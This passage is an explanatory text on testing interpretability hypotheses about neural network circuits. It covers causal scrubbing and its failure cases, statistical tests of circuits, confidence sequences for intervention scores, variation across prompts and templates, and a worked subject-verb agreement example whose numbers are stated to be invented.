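3. A's activation may now come from any input whose first number is above 3, such as (4, 9, 1), and B's from any input whose second number is at most 3, such as (2, 1, 8). C's activation comes from a random input.
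4. Only the first number should matter to A, so A receives the 4 from (4, 9, 1) and takes its other two numbers from another random input. B gets the same treatment with its second number.
5. The network computes its answer from this mixture. If the hypothesis is right, it should do about as well as on (5, 6, 7).

After many rounds, the researcher compares the average loss with and without the swaps. A common summary is the share of the loss recovered,

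$$\frac{L_\text{random} - L_\text{scrubbed}}{L_\text{random} - L_\text{model}}$$

where $L_\text{random}$ is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs.

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing on a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Under one hypothesis, three attention heads supply the answer; two check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing parentheses, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. Causal scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis, including the claim that no other head passes anything important to the output.

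The test becomes stricter as the hypothesis becomes more specific. The hypothesis "the whole network computes the answer" allows no swaps inside the network, so it passes without explaining anything. Redwood Research suggests starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the loss.

### False hypotheses that pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Lindner and colleagues tried the method on small hand-written programs whose correct explanations they already knew. It often worked well. One program added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct hypothesis had a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for random labels, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the order wrong.

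But the method can't distinguish between two procedures that always give the same result. If part of a network sorts a list, the hypotheses "it uses quicksort" and "it uses mergesort" both pass unless they also specify the intermediate steps and where the network performs them. The two procedures may still behave differently on inputs outside the test set.

A more serious failure occurs when errors cancel. Another program added up a list of numbers but always gave an answer 2 too high. The last number was either 1 or −1. According to a false hypothesis, the program ignored this number, so causal scrubbing could swap it freely.

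| Last number | Swapped for | Error after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual inputs, which would reveal the problem here. Squared error would also reveal it, because its average rises from 4 to 6.

Their other example of cancellation has a simpler remedy, which is to check the full-model effect before running the test. The task is to say whether two bits differ, but the program always returns the first bit. The false hypothesis that it returns the second bit has the same expected loss of 0.5, which Scheurer and colleagues count as full recovery. But random labels also give a loss of 0.5, so the full-model effect is zero and the formula above divides zero by zero.

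Comparing each scrubbed output with the program's original output would expose both false hypotheses, since about half of the outputs change. But a hypothesis would then also have to explain the model's random quirks, even if they don't affect its average performance.

A comment on the post describes causal scrubbing as a way to derive a demanding prediction from a hypothesis. A false hypothesis can lead to a true prediction, so passing is limited evidence. Failure is more informative, but it counts only against the hypothesis as written. If a head carries the subject's number and position, a hypothesis that mentions only the number may fail even though it is partly right.

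### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Causal scrubbing produces a loss but no rule for deciding whether that loss is too high. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns several requirements for circuits into statistical tests. Each test has a null hypothesis, which the researcher rejects only if the data would be very unlikely under that hypothesis.

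Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The null hypothesis is that the circuit scores higher than the model on 40% to 60% of inputs, so neither is reliably better.
- **Independence.** The null hypothesis is that, after removal of the circuit, the scores of what remains are statistically independent of the intact model's scores. If they still rise and fall together, some relevant information lies outside the circuit.
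- **Minimality.** The null hypothesis is that removing a given connection changes the score more than at least 90% of removals of irrelevant connections do. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new connections.

The tests covered two compiled Tracr circuits, which passed every test, and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit, which continues repeated text, comes from a two-layer model.

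| Circuit | Inputs on which it beats the model | p-value for independence | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | 0.669 | Yes |
| IOI | 24% | 0.01 | No |
| Greater-Than | 7% | below 0.001 | No |
| Docstring | 10% | 0.01 | Unclear |

None of the four circuits is equivalent to its model, and only the induction circuit passes the independence test. The main text reports that the Docstring circuit is minimal, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of its connections are significant.

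The equivalence test is a strange measure of similarity. A circuit fails if it scores 0.001 below the model on every input, but passes if it scores far higher on half of the inputs and far lower on the rest. The test also doesn't work for the Tracr circuits, which tie with their models on every input. Shi and colleagues counted these circuits as passing because they are identical to their models by design.

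A circuit passes each of the three tests when the researcher fails to reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely when the sample is small or noisy. The induction data contain only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The p-value of 0.669 is therefore weak evidence that the induction circuit contains everything relevant.

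Shi and colleagues removed single connections from the full circuit and found that about 20% of the IOI connections, and about half of the Greater-Than connections, could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The IOI result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that every head in their circuit was needed, but they tested whole heads and could choose which other heads to remove first.

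### Comparison with random circuits

Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones, and a circuit passes these by rejecting the null hypothesis. In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, so a circuit must beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% level. They built the random circuits from complete paths between input and output, which makes the comparison fairer because disconnected parts would be easy to beat.

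The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than even random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a very large random circuit can still lack something essential. If a mechanism needs 100 particular connections, a random circuit that keeps each connection with 90% probability will keep all 100 only about 3 times in 100,000.

In the other test, removing each of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. This no longer held for Docstring when the random circuits could include any part of the model.

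Removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit by resampling did more damage than removing everything. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern for the IOI heads, but it disappeared with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit. They describe the published circuits as far from random but also far from ideal.

### How certain is an average?

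An intervention score is an average over the inputs and interventions that the researcher chose. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes it as

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\; I \sim \Pi}\,[Y(X, I)]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of inputs, $\Pi$ is the distribution of interventions, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. The choice of $\Pi$ can matter a great deal. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, and then swapped random activations between images in both the original and the smaller network. When each activation had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed 99% of the time. At 50%, they agreed 69% of the time.

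Once $\mathcal{D}$ and $\Pi$ are fixed, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple interval. With $n$ independent samples, the observed average is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. For 95% confidence and 200 samples, this is $\sqrt{\ln(40)/400} \approx 0.096$. An observed average of 0.80 therefore gives an interval from about 0.70 to 0.90. Halving the width takes four times as many samples.

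The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, which 200 interventions on the same ten sentences would not be.

The interval also assumes a single planned test. If a researcher scores all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 200 prompts each and reports the best one, that head may have scored highest by chance. A Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests, which widens each interval from ±0.096 to ±0.147.

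### Looking at the results early

Researchers often check a score while an experiment is still running and stop when it looks good. Each check is another opportunity to be fooled by chance, so an ordinary 95% interval no longer has a 95% chance of containing the true value.

Asiaee's solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true average with a joint probability of at least 95%. The simplest version spreads the permitted 5% error over every possible stopping point, giving sample size $n$ a share of

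$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These shares add up to $\delta$. Being allowed to stop at any time increases the half-width at 200 samples from 0.096 to 0.192.

A more efficient version uses betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true average is not some candidate value $m$. After a score $Y$, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda(Y - m)$$

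where the gambler chooses $\lambda$ before seeing the score. If $m$ is the true average, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every value of $m$ against which the gambler reaches 20. Suppose $m$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and every score is 0.9. Each score then multiplies the money by 1.2, and 17 scores are enough to rule out 0.5. When scores vary little, the interval shrinks quickly.

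Asiaee used this method on circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small. The experiment restored a few heads in a corrupted run and measured the share of the logit difference this recovered, clamped between 0 and 1. "Certified" means the lower end of the interval passes the threshold.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Samples to certify 0.90 | Samples to certify 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
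| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

After 2,000 samples, the betting intervals were about ±0.005, compared with ±0.070 for the simpler sequence. The simpler sequence needed 1,875 samples to certify 0.90 for the 13 heads.

The three heads are the Name Movers. Their high score is unsurprising, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that two of them had the largest effects of all heads when restored. But the restored activations already contain the results of earlier steps, such as detecting the repeated name, so a precise score of 0.964 doesn't show that three heads explain how the model does the task. Asiaee makes the general point that the intervals measure how well an experiment estimates a score, not whether the score captures the mechanism.

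The method also lets researchers focus the search on interventions that seem likely to fail. It gives less weight to interventions that the search selects more often, so that the average still reflects the original $\Pi$. But in tests on the digit network, the search was no faster than random sampling. Showing that a poor explanation had a fidelity below 0.70 took a median of 118 samples with a search that learned from earlier failures and 88 with random sampling. Certifying a good explanation at 0.90 took a median of 3,800 samples with that search and 1,217 with random sampling.

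### Variation between samples and templates

An interval around a circuit's score doesn't show whether another sample of prompts would have led to the same circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies this kind of variation and two others.

To measure how much a circuit changes with the sample of prompts, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, extracted a circuit from each set, and compared the connections. Part of the instability comes from how EAP-IG scores connections. It multiplies the average slope of the metric by the total change in an activation, even if most of that change happens where the slope is far from average. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there,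 while the slope is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1, while CEAP gives 2, which is how much the metric changed. CEAP's circuits overlapped between samples at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

Rewording the prompts had a larger effect. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups had almost no connections in common. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because the number of possible wordings is practically unlimited.

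This may be too pessimistic. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found for common and rare words also differed but worked on one another's inputs, so when circuits for different templates overlap little, each should also be tested on the other template's inputs. Wu, Tonin and Cevher do report one such failure, in which an intervention that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt encouraged singular verbs on another. They also found that circuits for different templates overlapped more in models with sparser weights, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks, so the increase isn't clear evidence of a shared mechanism.

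The remaining variation is between individual prompts. On one prompt, the distance between normalised faithfulness and 1 was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections but about 80 for a larger circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher trace such extremes mostly to small effects in the full model, and the raw differences between circuit and model were smaller on prompts with small effects. They consider this variation largely harmless. Variation between templates is a bigger problem for an interval, because 10,000 prompts from one template can produce a very precise estimate that is wrong for another template.

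### One claim, tested in order

Suppose a researcher studies a model with 144 attention heads and suspects that six of them, in layers 5 to 8, carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural. After "The keys near the cabinet", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". All the numbers below are invented.

The first step is to state the claim and its rivals. The claim is that the outputs of these six heads at the last word encode whether the subject is singular or plural, and that the model uses this to choose the verb. The outputs could instead encode the number of the nearest noun ("cabinet"), the subject itself ("keys"), or a choice already made between "is" and "are".

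The researcher can test these explanations against each other by copying the heads' outputs from one run into another. Copying from "The keys near the cabinet" into "The key near the cabinets" should move the model towards "are" if the heads carry the subject's number, and towards "is" if they carry the nearest noun's number. Copying from "The dogs near the cabinet" into "The keys near the cabinet" should change nothing if the heads carry only number, but should make "bark" more likely if they carry the noun. If the heads carry a finished choice between "is" and "are", copying their outputs should not affect the choice between "has" and "have".

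**2. Check the full-model effect.** The metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". It averages 2.2 for plural subjects and −1.8 for singular ones, so the effect is 4.0, with a 95% interval from 3.8 to 4.2.

**3. Fix the metric and interventions.** Before running the main test, the researcher writes down the metric, the heads, the word position, the source of the replacement values and the number of prompt pairs. In this example, the replacement values come from a prompt whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, and there are 200 prompt pairs. A researcher who wants to stop early should plan to use a confidence sequence.

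**4. Compare with the whole residual stream and with random heads.** Copying the six heads from plural to singular prompts raises the metric by 2.8. Copying the entire residual stream at the same position after layer 8 raises it by 3.5, so the six heads produce 80% of that effect. The researcher also copies 100 random sets of six other heads from the same layers. Their average effect is 0.2, and the largest is 0.9.

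**5. Test necessity, sufficiency and specificity.** To test necessity, the researcher gives the six heads their singular outputs in plural prompts. The metric falls by 1.8, or 45% of the full-model effect, so other components also carry grammatical number or compensate for the loss. To test sufficiency, the researcher repeats the copying from plural to singular prompts but holds all the other heads at their singular values. The metric rises by 2.0, or 50% of the effect. To test specificity, the researcher measures how much the necessity test changes two control behaviours, the choice of tense and the choice between "he" and "she". These change by 0.2 and 0.4, so specificity is 1.8/(1.8 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.75.

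**6. Inspect complete outputs and errors.** When the researcher copies the heads' outputs from plural to singular prompts, "are" is the most likely word in the whole vocabulary on 72% of the pairs, and a word other than "is" or "are" is most likely on 3%. The same copying also shifts the model's predictions from "has" towards "have". Swapping the heads' outputs between "keys" and "dogs" prompts hardly changes any word's probability. The researcher then swaps the outputs between prompts whose subjects have the same number. The model keeps 97% of its right answers but only 8 of its 20 errors, so the claim does not explain the errors.

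**7. Repeat on held-out inputs.** The researcher tests new nouns in four new templates, with 50 pairs of prompts per template. The score is the share of pairs in which copying the heads makes the model prefer "are" to "is". The scores are 0.84, 0.82 and 0.80 in three templates with phrases such as "near the cabinet", but 0.18 in a template with clauses such as "that the man holds". The average of 0.66 is a poor summary because no template's score falls within its Hoeffding interval, which runs from 0.56 to 0.76.

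If an earlier test had failed, a narrower conclusion might still have been possible.

| Test | Invented failure | What the researcher could still conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rival explanation | Copying the heads moves the model towards "is" when only the nearest noun is singular | The heads may carry the nearest noun's number |
| Full-model effect | 0.1, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.3 | The model shows no clear preference here for the heads to explain |
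| Fixed choices | The researcher tried ten metrics and reported the best | The heads are worth testing again on new prompts |
| Whole state | The heads have an effect of 2.8, but the whole state has an effect of 0.1 | The heads can change the verb, but other signals may normally cancel their effect |
| Random heads | 30 of 100 random sets do as well | Heads in these layers affect the verb, but these six are not special |
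| Necessity | The metric falls by only 0.1 | The heads can influence the verb, but the model can manage without them |
| Sufficiency | The metric rises by only 0.1 with the other heads fixed | The heads may influence the verb through other heads |
| Specificity | 0.2 | The heads affect verb choice along with much else |
| Complete outputs | Some third word wins on 60% of the pairs | The intervention changes the preference between two verbs but disrupts the prediction |
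| Held-out inputs | The effect appears only with the original nouns | The heads may carry information about those nouns rather than number in general |

From these results, the researcher can claim that when a phrase such as "near the cabinet" separates subject and verb, these six heads carry much of the information about the subject's number that the model uses to choose the right verb. The claim does not extend to sentences with clauses such as "that the man holds", where the model may use other heads.
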